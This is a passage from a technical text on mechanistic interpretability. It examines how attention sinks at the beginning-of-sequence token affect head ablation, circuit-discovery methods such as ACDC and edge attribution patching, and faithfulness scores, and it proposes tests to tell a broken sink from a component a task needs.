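For the method, Stolfo and colleagues cite *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), which examined how a small model predicts argument names in a function's documentation. The model's head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1) acted as an induction head after some tokens and attended to the most recent tokens after others. After most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to BOS, and Heimersheim and Janiak interpreted this as the head being inactive.

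They changed another head's attention by hand, shifting it between BOS and two copies of an argument name, though they did not use the term "BOS ablation". Forcing all of the attention onto BOS is the extreme case of that experiment. Stolfo and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of attention patterns by Vig and Belinkov for the observation that inactive heads often attend to BOS.

### Removing heads that mostly attend to BOS

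If a head is idle when it attends to BOS, removing a head that attends mostly to BOS should have little effect. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models. They measured each head's average attention to BOS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, then removed heads by zeroing their part of W_O, which sets a head's output to zero at every position. Removing any single head with high attention to BOS left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. Removing heads with low attention to BOS had more varied effects and sometimes clearly reduced accuracy.

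Next, they removed an eighth of the heads at once, choosing those that attended most to BOS outside the first and last layers. The table shows scores before and after, with accuracy averaged over eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
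| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model. When the researchers instead used a standard method, choosing what to remove by the size of weights and activations, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 5.4 points. Attention to BOS is therefore a useful guide to which heads matter least on these tests.

The other two columns show that the heads had some use. Llama's perplexity rose by almost half, and Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One possible reason for the GSM8K drop is that the researchers measured attention to BOS on MMLU questions, and a head that is idle there may be active in a long calculation. Errors can also accumulate when the model writes out a solution instead of choosing between a few answers.

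Removing such an idle head does little harm because it takes away only the head's small output and leaves the other heads their sink. Masking the sink can severely damage the model because every head that relied on it then brings in the other tokens at full strength. In the four-token example, removing the idle head lowers the total by 1.11, while masking its sink raises it by 3.56. Sok and colleagues also distinguish the BOS token, which the whole model may need, from the individual heads that attend to it.

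This argument holds only if the idle head's output is small. A head that always attends to BOS may instead supply a constant vector that later layers depend on, and its attention map would look the same. Comparing BOS ablation, which keeps the constant vector, with zeroing the head's output, which removes it, can distinguish these cases. If only zeroing harms performance, the model depends on the vector.

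Early layers are another exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had high average attention to BOS, yet removing their heads sometimes reduced accuracy. Zeroing a head's part of W_O also removes the head's output at the first position, where early attention outputs help mark the token that will become the sink. Removing an early head could therefore weaken the sink for all later heads. Repeating the experiment with BOS ablation, or without zeroing the head at the first position, would test this explanation.

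### Active heads that look idle

Average attention to BOS is an imperfect sign of an idle head. L5H1 in GPT-2 Small gives BOS more than 60% of its attention on ordinary text, yet it has a strong effect on repeated text. A head that matters only for rare inputs can have an even higher average, so the average should come from the prompts used in the experiment.

Even on the right prompts, a head can attend mainly to BOS and still affect the answer. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2 9B learns a changed arithmetic rule from examples. After seeing sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the model often completes 3+3 with 7. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change can reach only chosen later components. Four of the heads that directly affected the answer were in the last two layers and attended mainly to BOS and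 the current token.

Heads that attend mainly to the current token can affect the answer, even though they appear to do little because they bring in almost nothing from other positions. The current token's residual stream already contains the output of earlier heads that carry the +1 rule. Ye and colleagues found that those earlier heads influence the answer partly through the values of the last-layer heads, which seem to combine information at the final position. A search for idle heads therefore needs to consider heads that attend to the current token separately.

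The opposite mistake is also possible, since a head can be idle without attending to BOS. In Llama-2-7B, Ye and colleagues found two heads that attend heavily to the first line break, and suggest this may serve the same purpose as attending to BOS. This is plausible because the first line break can carry massive activations in this model.

For some heads, the choice of ablation makes no visible difference. Ye and colleagues ablated six heads that carry the +1 rule, using zeros, means from ordinary sums or activations from a matching ordinary prompt. With each method, accuracy on the changed sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Small differences between the methods would not show up in accuracies of 0% and 100%, but the agreement between methods is good evidence that these heads matter for the task.

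The amount of attention to BOS can also be a signal. In the model that Heimersheim and Janiak studied, head 1.2 divides its attention between BOS and copies of an argument name. It has one copy to attend to in the function's definition and two in the documentation, so BOS receives less attention in the documentation. When they varied this division by hand, only BOS's share affected performance. That share changed how much a later head attended to names in the documentation, which could lead it to the wrong answer.

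Patching head 1.2 at any one position had a small effect, changing the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one by at most 0.20, compared with an average gap of 0.5. Still, full attention to BOS is not a neutral setting for this head, because BOS ablation would remove the difference between the definition and the documentation and also push the later head's attention in one direction.

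Head 1.2 works by changing where a later head attends. Olsson and colleagues (2022) excluded such effects by using pattern-preserving ablation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They first ran the model normally and recorded every head's attention weights. In a second run, they zeroed one head's output and made all the heads reuse the recorded weights. The ablated head could then affect the prediction directly or through the values that later heads read, but not through their queries and keys.

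In a pattern-preserving ablation, every later head keeps its usual attention to the sink, so damage cannot come from heads shifting their attention away from it. But the method would miss head 1.2's effect on later attention, and much of the contribution of the heads that help induction heads find the right token. Comparing the result with an ordinary zero ablation of the same head shows how much of that head's effect depends on changes in later attention.

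## How circuit-discovery methods handle the first position

Ablating one head at a time shows which heads matter, but not which of them pass information to each other. Circuit-discovery methods use software to search for those connections, because even a small model has tens of thousands of them. As a result, the experimenter rarely decides how to treat the first position. Its treatment depends instead on the choice of replacement activation and on whether the circuit distinguishes between positions.

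### Testing connections one at a time

These methods treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the heads, the MLPs and the final scores for each possible next token, known as logits. Every node reads the residual stream, which is the sum of what earlier nodes wrote:

input(v) = Σ z(u), summing over all nodes u before v

Here z(u) is the output of node u. An edge connects u to v because z(u) is one term in the sum that forms v's input. To cut that edge, the experimenter replaces z(u) with another value z*(u) in that sum only, while all other nodes still receive the original. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

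Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm named ACDC that tests these edges one by one. It starts at the output and works back toward the input. At each node it cuts every incoming edge in turn and measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. ACDC removes an edge permanently if

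KL(full model, graph without the edge) − KL(full model, current graph) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with two digits above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

By default, ACDC takes replacement activations from a corrupted prompt, so it performs resample ablation on single edges. In the corrupted version of the war prompt, the starting year ends in 01. Both versions open with the same words, so their activations at those positions are identical, and cutting an edge there changes nothing. Prompts that differ only in their names also tend to share an opening word such as "When". In these tasks, patching leaves the first position unchanged even without a BOS token. The token makes a difference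 when the corrupted prompt starts with a different word.

When ACDC removes an edge, the edge still delivers the corrupted activation, which at the first position equals the clean one. An edge that matters only for what it carries at that position therefore has no measurable effect, and ACDC removes it at any threshold above zero. The removal does no harm, and the attention sink still functions without appearing in the circuit.

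Ablating with zeros gives a different circuit. If ACDC zeroes the edge to a later head from the MLP that writes the massive activations, that head no longer receives them and may lose its sink. The edge then looks essential, whatever the task. Conmy and colleagues ran their experiments with both zeros and corrupted activations, but preferred corrupted activations because more interpretability projects had used them. They also cite Chan and colleagues' argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could produce.

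Conmy and colleagues' test models included two compiled transformers with known circuits, one of which is the model described earlier that computes the proportion of x's. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with corrupted activations. However, Conmy and colleagues had counted edges that carry only constant information as part of the correct circuits. Miller and colleagues later counted only the edges that matter under resampling, and all three discovery methods they tested then recovered the circuits perfectly. Whether a search should find edges that maintain an attention sink likewise depends on the replacement value.

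### Scoring connections with gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of all edges at once from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the estimate as

score(u → v) = (z*(u) − z(u)) · ∇M(v)

M is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. ∇M(v) is its gradient with respect to v's input, or how fast M changes with each coordinate of that input. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations gives a linear estimate of how cutting the edge would change M.

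In a component-level graph, the score of an edge is the sum over all positions t:

score(u → v) = Σ (z*(u, t) − z(u, t)) · ∇M(v, t)

With a fixed BOS token, z*(u, 0) equals z(u, 0), so the term for the first position is exactly zero, whatever the gradient. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, but it still multiplies that average by z*(u, 0) − z(u, 0), so the term remains zero.

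Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) observed this result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of how Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt had 22 tokens including a BOS token, and the corrupted version changed only the last five. When they computed EAP-IG scores separately for each position, the 17 unchanged positions scored exactly zero in all 75 runs, and the last position received 64% to 74% of the total.

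The word to be copied was at one of those 17 positions, and the model could not have answered without it. A score of zero therefore means only that the two prompts are the same at that position, and the model may still use it.

### What a zero baseline does to the score

If the replacement is zero, the first position's term becomes

−z(u, 0) · ∇M(v, 0)

For the MLP that writes the massive activations, z(u, 0) has coordinates in the hundreds or thousands. Even so, normalization can make the scores of that MLP's edges far too small.

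Node v normalizes its input h before using it. Doubling h therefore changes nothing, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the formula. If M does not change when h grows or shrinks, the gradient must be perpendicular to h:

h · ∇M(v, 0) = 0

Since h is the sum of all the outputs that v reads, the zero-baseline scores of all edges into v at this position add up to zero. The MLP that writes the massive activations supplies almost all of h, so its output is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient is small as well, because changing one coordinate by one unit barely changes the direction of a vector thousands of units long.

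Suppose an MLP writes 3,000 in one coordinate and the rest of the residual stream has length 28, roughly as in GPT-2 Small. The table shows what v receives if normalization scales the vector to length one.

| | Massive coordinate | Length of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Before cutting the edge | 0.99996 | 0.009 |
| After zeroing, estimated from the gradient | 0.99987 | 0.019 |
| After zeroing, actual | 0 | 1 |

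The gradient predicts almost no change, but v receives a completely different vector. Edge attribution with zeros can therefore rank an edge near the bottom even though cutting it would destroy the sink for that head. ACDC with zeros would avoid this error because it cuts the edge and measures the result.

Averaging gradients along the path does not reliably solve the problem. If the massive coordinate shrinks from 3,000 to 0 in equal steps, about 96% of the change in its normalized value happens below 100, in the last 3% of the path. Ten evenly spaced points would sample that stretch at most once. An experimenter who scores edges against a zero baseline should cut some low-scoring edges from early MLPs and measure the effect directly.

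### Conventions in published work

Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test as a combination of six choices:

- the parts of the model that count as nodes, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions to ablate
- whether to put corrupted activations into a clean run or clean activations into a corrupted one
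- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. Three treated all token positions alike, and three distinguished between them. The docstring study distinguished between them when searching for the circuit but not when evaluating it. The first position is not a separate choice in this scheme. A test that ablates all positions includes it, and a test with specific positions includes it only if it is listed.

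The best-known circuit with specific positions is the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 Small for indirect objects. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit assigns its heads to five roles in the sentence:

| Role | Token in the example |
|---|---|
| IO, the indirect object | Mary |
| S1, the first mention of the subject | the first "John" |
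| S1+1, the token after S1 | went |
| S2, the second mention of the subject | the second "John" |
| End, the last token | to |

The first position has no role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues tested. They kept each head's activations only at its assigned positions and replaced the rest, including all activations at the first position, with means. They computed these means separately at each position over prompts with three unrelated names. With a fixed BOS token, the replacement changes nothing at the first position, because the activations there are the same for every prompt. Without one, the result depends on which prompts are averaged, since some sentence templates open with "When" and others with "Then" or "After".

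By this test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, while resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ignoring token positions. Ablating edges at specific positions matches the proposed circuit most closely, but the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. If all the prompts began with the same BOS token, neither averaging nor resampling would change the activations at the first position, so none of these differences can come from there. Faithfulness scores are therefore sensitive to the ablation settings even when the sink is intact.

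Other researchers exempt the first position explicitly. Li and Janson leave it at its clean value in every ablation, including those they use to find circuits. The circuit-tracer library builds circuits from learned features instead of whole heads and MLPs. One of its case studies, on language, changes a feature at "all non-BOS positions".

The table compares these conventions.

| Method or study | Treatment of the first position | Usual replacement | Effect there with a fixed BOS token |
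|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Janson's optimal ablation | Left alone | A trained constant elsewhere | None |
| circuit-tracer's language case study | Excluded from interventions | Changed feature values elsewhere | None |
| Indirect-object circuit | Ablated, since it has no role | Mean at each position | None |
| Position-aware edge attribution patching | Own node, or part of a span of words | Another prompt's activation, or a mean | None from replacing its own activations |
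| ACDC | Merged with all other positions | Corrupted prompt's activation | None, unless the replacement is zero |
| The 75 Pythia circuits | Merged with all other positions | Corrupted prompt's activation | None, except in a check with zeros |

As the last column shows, all six conventions treat the first position's own activations the same way when every prompt begins with a fixed BOS token and the replacements come from matching positions. Researchers who work under these conditions can therefore go a long time without thinking about the issue. The conventions differ when someone switches to zeros, omits the BOS token or pools means over positions.

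Papers state few of these choices. The main text of Conmy and colleagues' ACDC paper does not mention the BOS token. The paper allows a graph to have a separate node for each token position, but its graph of GPT-2 Small has a single node for each head and MLP. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more explicit, reporting that TransformerLens added a BOS token to their prompts when the model ran.

An experimenter can use a merged graph and still leave the first position intact. Li and Janson build the circuit from whole components, but their code skips position zero when it cuts edges. This exemption changes no result under resample ablation with a fixed BOS token, but under zero ablation it prevents direct damage to the attention sink.

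### Giving each position its own node

Haklay and colleagues argue that merging positions distorts the ranking of edges in two ways. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, so an edge with a large positive effect at one position and negative effects elsewhere may score near zero. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing only the sample of prompts changed 3.9%. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. A zero baseline also distorts the scores, because the first position then contributes a term that may be unrelated to the task.

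Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions. A head at position t has three edges to each position it can attend to: one for that position's key, one for its value and one for the query at t. To score one of these edges, the method replaces that key, value or query, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient. It calculates the softmax in full, so the linear approximation applies only to what happens after the head.

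With a fixed BOS token, the key and value at the first position are the same in both runs, so their edges score zero. The query edge can still have a nonzero score because the query at t varies between prompts. Patching this edge replaces that query only where the head compares it with the key at the first position.

The induction head from the earlier four-token example shows how large this effect can be. On "Ada Lovelace Ada", the exponentials of its scores are 12 for BOS, 1 for each "Ada" and 6 for "Lovelace", and its output is 3.80. Suppose that the query from "Ada Lovelace Bob" raises the exponential for BOS to 97. Replacing the query for BOS alone gives 97, 1, 6 and 1, which add up to 105. With the same values as before, the output is

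(97 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 6 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 105 = 1.53

Patching the head's whole output would lower it to 1.11, so this one edge accounts for 2.27 of the total drop of 2.69. A position-aware circuit can therefore include an edge from the BOS token even though the token carries no information about the prompt. The edge represents a change in how much the head attends to BOS.

Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths by dividing each prompt into labelled spans, a division they call a schema. All the tokens in a span share a node. Their hand-made schema for the indirect-object task starts with a span named "Prefix" that contains "When", and the first span in the war prompts is "The". They never mention the BOS token, and the token lists they gave to a language model so that it could generate schemas also begin with ordinary words.

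The size of their graphs suggests that there was no node for a BOS token. They print the number of edges for the war prompts as "423,59.0", which seems to have a misplaced comma or a missing digit. These prompts have 12 ordinary tokens. By their definition of the graph, GPT-2 Small has 423,588 edges on a prompt of 12 tokens and 461,695 on one of 13, so the printed count fits 12 positions. The model may have run without a BOS token, or the graph may merely have left it out.

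The distinction matters most for their third task, which tests Llama-3-8B for gender bias in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The first span, "The doctor", is also the correct answer to who "she" is. If the model ran without a BOS token, its attention sink was probably on "The". A head that shifted attention toward or away from the sink could then produce an edge to the first span, and the circuit would seem to show the head retrieving the answer. Giving the first token its own span would prevent this confusion.

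The main result still holds. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than merged ones. On the war prompts, they used orders of magnitude fewer edges. These prompts all have the same length and structure, so each position has the same role in every prompt.

### Faithfulness and the fully ablated model

The simplest measure of faithfulness divides the circuit's score on the task by the full model's. Haklay and colleagues use this ratio, and so did Wang and colleagues for the indirect-object circuit. Its weakness is that a model with everything ablated may still get a score above or below zero. A common alternative therefore subtracts that score from both terms:

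faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(empty)) / (M(full) − M(empty))

M(circuit) is the score when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, and M(empty) is the score when the experimenter ablates everything. An empty circuit gets 0% and the full model gets 100%. The same formula can also be written as

faithfulness = 1 − (M(full) − M(circuit)) / (M(full) − M(empty))

If zeroing everything breaks the sink and makes the model collapse, M(empty) becomes very low and the denominator very large. The fraction shrinks, so the score of every circuit that has not collapsed moves closer to 100%.

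Suppose M is the log probability of the right answer, and the full model scores −1. With resampling, the empty circuit scores −6, because the model still produces sensible text but can no longer predict the answer. Zeroing breaks the attention sink, and the empty circuit scores −16.

| Circuit | Its score | Faithfulness if M(empty) = −6 | Faithfulness if M(empty) = −16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the task's components, with a working sink | −3 | 60% | 87% |
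| A working sink and nothing else | −6 | 0% | 67% |

Measured against the broken baseline, a circuit with no components for the task appears to explain two thirds of the model's performance, only because it keeps the model functional. Conversely, a circuit that contains every component for the task but lacks the MLP that creates the sink might perform as badly as the baseline and score about 0%.

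The size of the error depends on the metric. A logit difference is less affected than a log-probability, because a collapsed model may give both names about the same logit, leaving M(empty) near zero. But the collapsed model may also happen to give one name a higher logit. If the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, faithfulness is 75% when M(empty) is 0, 67% when it is 1, and 80% when it is −1.

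The simple ratio avoids a broken baseline, but the circuit's score still comes from a heavily ablated run, in which the model may also collapse. Reporting all three raw scores next to the percentage lets readers see whether the model collapsed.

The averaging method also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher results. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, making the denominator tiny.

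### BOS tokens in 75 Pythia circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same kind of circuit with resample, mean and zero ablation. Each prompt consists of a BOS token, five random words, a target word, ten filler words and the same five random words again, after which the model should predict the target. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and five sets of prompts that differed in how common the words were. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of model and prompt set, which produced 75 circuits.

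Their main question was whether models process rare and common words through different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word sets shared on average only 37% of their combined edges. But edges found for only one word set helped almost as much on the others, so the structural differences did not reflect different mechanisms.

Many of these set-specific edges involved heads that attend to the BOS token. The researchers call a head a BOS-sink head if its attention to BOS at the last position averages more than 0.3 and no other pattern is comparably strong. By this definition, 35% of heads in the smallest model and 67% in the largest are BOS-sink heads. They are underrepresented among the heads that all five word sets share.

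To see whether these heads matter, the researchers removed all their edges from the circuits and compared the result with removing the same number of random edges. They did this for only two of the models because the larger ones needed too much memory.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full circuit | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| Without BOS-sink edges | 22.4% | 76.7% |
| Without as many random edges | 0.9% | 3.4% |

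Removing the BOS-sink edges lowered performance by 67 percentage points in the smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Removing random edges lowered it by 89 and 93 points. Edges of BOS-sink heads are therefore less important than average, but they still matter. The random sets are a demanding comparison because they can include edges of the heads that do the copying.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that BOS-sink heads suppress competing signals, but their experiment does not show that the BOS token itself is needed. If they removed edges by resampling, as in their main experiments, the BOS position kept all its activations, and the loss came entirely from the last five positions, where the two prompts differ. The heads' output at those positions depends partly on how much they attend to BOS and partly on which other tokens they attend to. A head can qualify as a BOS-sink head with only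 a third of its attention on BOS, leaving the other two-thirds for other tokens.

The replacement value had a much larger effect than the choice of edges. The next table shows the positions where each replacement can change an activation (BOS is position 0) and how accurate the circuits remained.

| Replacement for edges outside the circuit | Positions it can change | Accuracy of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
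| Corrupted prompt's activation | 17 to 21 | 88% to 96% from 160M up, 42% in the 70M model |
| Mean at each position | 1 to 21 | 14% to 68% |
| Zero | 0 to 21 | At most 0.5% from 410M up |

Mean ablation does more damage than resampling, at least partly because it also erases the particular words at positions 1 to 16, including the target. Only zero ablation changes the activation at the BOS position.

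The researchers attribute the collapse under zeros to cutting most of the edges at once, which pushes activations outside their normal range. A broken sink could also contribute. ACDC chose the circuits by resampling, so what an edge carries at the BOS position did not count toward keeping it. When zeros replace the missing edges, many heads may no longer receive the massive activations from which they compute the sink's key. If so, the same would happen to any circuit found by resampling and then tested with zeros.

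The researchers also ran a more lenient test that keeps all outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, and its results fit this explanation. Under zero ablation, accuracy in the models from 410M up rose from 0.5% or less to between 35% and 90%. If the MLPs that create the sink have at least one edge in the circuit, every later head receives their output again in this test. But the test also restores many edges that carry information for the task, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the sink alone.

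Other evidence suggests the sink is only part of the explanation. Pythia-12B's perplexity less than doubled when Xiao and colleagues dropped its initial tokens from the cache. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 Small, zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation even though the first position kept its clean value.

The published accuracies combine all positions, so they do not show how much of the collapse comes from the BOS token. Zeroing the same edges only at positions 1 to 21 would separate the effect of BOS from that of the other positions. If accuracy stayed near zero, zeroing the other positions would be enough to explain the collapse. If accuracy rose to about the level of mean ablation, most of the gap between mean and zero ablation would come from the first position.

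## Telling a broken sink from a component the task needs

When zeroing a component ruins a model's performance on a task, there are two likely explanations. The component may carry information the task needs, or the ablation may have broken the attention sink, so that the model fails at everything. The task score can look the same in both cases.

Six tests help distinguish a broken sink from a component the task needs. They apply to zero ablation and any other replacement that changes the first position, such as noise or a pooled mean. Resample ablation with a fixed BOS token leaves that position unchanged, so it cannot break a sink there.

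### Six tests and an invented example

1. Measure the ablated model's loss on text unrelated to the task.
2. Repeat the ablation at every position except the first.
3. Repeat it at the first position only.
4. Restore the clean first position and leave the rest ablated.
5. Compare the sink score and the norm at the first position before and after.
6. Ablate an ordinary position as a control.

In an invented example, a model reads a BOS token followed by "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", 15 tokens in all. Its logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 3.0. Zeroing the output of an early MLP at all 15 positions reduces this difference to 0.0.

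| Where the experimenter zeroes the MLP's output | Logit difference | Loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Every position | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Every position except the first | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Only the first position | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| Every position, then restores the whole first position | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Every position, then restores only the massive coordinates there | 2.5 | 3.4 |
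| Only position 8, "shops" in the task prompt | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The ablation at every position also lowers the sink score from 85% to 2%, and it shrinks the vector at the first position from 300 times the average length elsewhere to 1.5 times. All the results indicate that this ablation breaks the sink. With the sink intact, the MLP accounts for a drop of only 0.4, and part of that may reflect slightly worse prediction in general.

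**Loss on unrelated text** should be measured on text that starts with the same BOS token as the task prompts and is about as long. To judge whether a rise in loss is large, an experimenter can compare the damaged model with a smaller intact one. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) does this for two 8-billion-parameter models, using intact models of 1 to 2 billion parameters as the reference.

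The model's predictions can also help tell the two cases apart. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed the single weight in Llama-7B that produces most of its massive activation. This roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised the probability of a full stop fivefold and of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. A model in this state may have no preference between "Mary" and "John", which would explain a logit difference of zero.

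For a single MLP, exempting the first position from ablation and restoring it afterward must give identical results. Later positions cannot influence the first one, so once its residual stream is clean again, it stays clean. If the results differ, the code has a mistake. Restoring only part of the vector adds information. In the example, restoring the massive coordinates alone recovers nearly all of the performance, so little else that the MLP writes at the first position matters.

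A score near zero after ablating the MLP at only the first position shows that the ablation can break the model through that position. It doesn't rule out that the task also needs the MLP at other positions, because a broken model scores about zero either way.

The norm at the first position is best expressed relative to the norms at other positions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that in Gemma 7B the BOS vector is long from the start, and the gap opens because the other vectors shrink. The sink score is also worth measuring, since it and the norm do not always change together. Across six models, the correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the BOS norm and in the share of heads with a sink averaged only 0.58. Comparisons should be made layer by layer, because the sink score can vary between layers even without an ablation, as it does in GPT OSS, which alternates between full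 attention and a short local window.

A good control position holds a word that the task does not depend on. Full stops and line breaks are poor choices because they may be sinks too. The second "John" is also a poor choice because a drop there could be a real effect on the task. Even a good control is an imperfect match, because zeroing the MLP there removes a much shorter vector than at the beginning-of-sequence position.

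### Other patterns of results

The same drop from 3.0 to 0.0 could have other causes. In this table, also invented, the loss on unrelated text is 3.2 before the ablation. The second and last columns describe the model after the ablation at every position.

| Role of the MLP | Loss on unrelated text | Logit difference, first position exempt | Logit difference, only first position ablated | Sink score at the first position |
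|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains the sink | 9.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | Near zero |
| Carries information for the task | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | Unchanged |
| Does both | 9.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Near zero |
| Is needed for all text | 7.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | Unchanged |
| Maintains a sink at another position | 9.4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | Near zero, as before |
| Maintains two sinks, either of which is enough | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | Near zero |

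When the MLP both supports the sink and contributes to the task, ablating it everywhere except the first position gives a drop of 1.8, and ablating it only at the first position gives a drop of 2.9. These add up to more than the total drop of 3.0, so they aren't shares of the total effect. The drop of 1.8 is the better estimate of what the MLP contributes to the task, because the model still works when the first position is exempt.

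An MLP that the model needs for all text and an MLP that maintains a sink outside the first position give similar task scores when ablated. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to check every position in the intact model for sinks, such as the one at the first full stop in Mistral-7B without a BOS token, and repeat the tests with the sink positions exempt from ablation.

A doubled BOS token can create two sinks. Each of the two partial ablations leaves one copy intact, so neither does much harm, while the full ablation removes both.

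### Evidence that preserving the sink preserves the model

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, ran tests much like these on LLaMA2 models, but removed directions of the residual stream instead of components. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into logits. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. Cancedda split the ranking into 20 equal bands and called the last band, which affects the logits least, the dark subspace.

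Removing the dark subspace after an early layer of LLaMA2-13B raised the loss considerably, because the attention heads' sink depends on it. The MLP in layer 3 (counting from zero) writes a vector with a very large norm at the BOS token, almost entirely in the dark subspace, and the heads then use that vector as their sink.

Three experiments support this explanation:

- **Every position except the first.** Cancedda swapped components of the residual stream between prompts, always at the same position. The BOS vector is the same on every prompt, so it did not change. Sparing the dark subspace from the swap brought no sudden improvement in loss.
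- **Only the first position.** Cancedda deleted components at the BOS token alone. This time, sparing the dark subspace made the loss drop abruptly.
- **Preserving the sink.** Cancedda kept the dark subspace and deleted the bands just before it. Deleting 25% of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The last result corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5, so the model is noticeably worse but far from collapse. Generated text shows a similar contrast. After a prompt about viewing grizzly bears, the model still wrote sensible sentences about bears when a filter kept the dark subspace, but it produced strings such as "the E, the S, the 15" when a filter removed dark directions after layer 3. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. But repetition is not a reliable sign of a broken sink, because the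 model also repeated itself when Cancedda deleted 10% of directions at random after the same layer.

These experiments are strong evidence that the sink explains most of the damage, but the first two differ in their replacement values as well as their positions. One swaps in components from other prompts, and the other deletes them. Also, the filter that preserves the sink keeps the dark subspace at every position, so its result does not show that restoring the first position alone would be enough.

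Restoration is especially useful when the damage is to the weights, because a changed weight acts at every position and the experimenter cannot exempt the first. Yu and colleagues zeroed a single weight in Llama-7B, which they call the super weight, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead left accuracy at 69.2%. When they zeroed the super weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy recovered to 50.1%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only from 1,211 to 721, compared with 5.67 in the original model.

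Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation accounts for only part of the super weight's effect. Restoring the activation may recover even less accuracy than they report. On two of the seven benchmarks, the reported scores after restoration match the original scores to two decimal places, which is implausible for a model with a perplexity of 721 and may be a copying error. On the other five, restoration recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy.

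However, this test restored only one activation. The related LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. If Llama-7B does too, zeroing the super weight would have weakened a second sink that the restoration did not repair. Restoring the whole vector at every sink would show how much of the damage remains.

*IntactKV* (2024) applies the same idea to quantized models, which store their weights at reduced precision. It computes the keys and values of the initial tokens with the original model and supplies them to the quantized one. This compensates for some of the quantization error. An experimenter could use the same technique to restore what later tokens read from the first position without changing the residual stream there.

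### Controls matched for general damage

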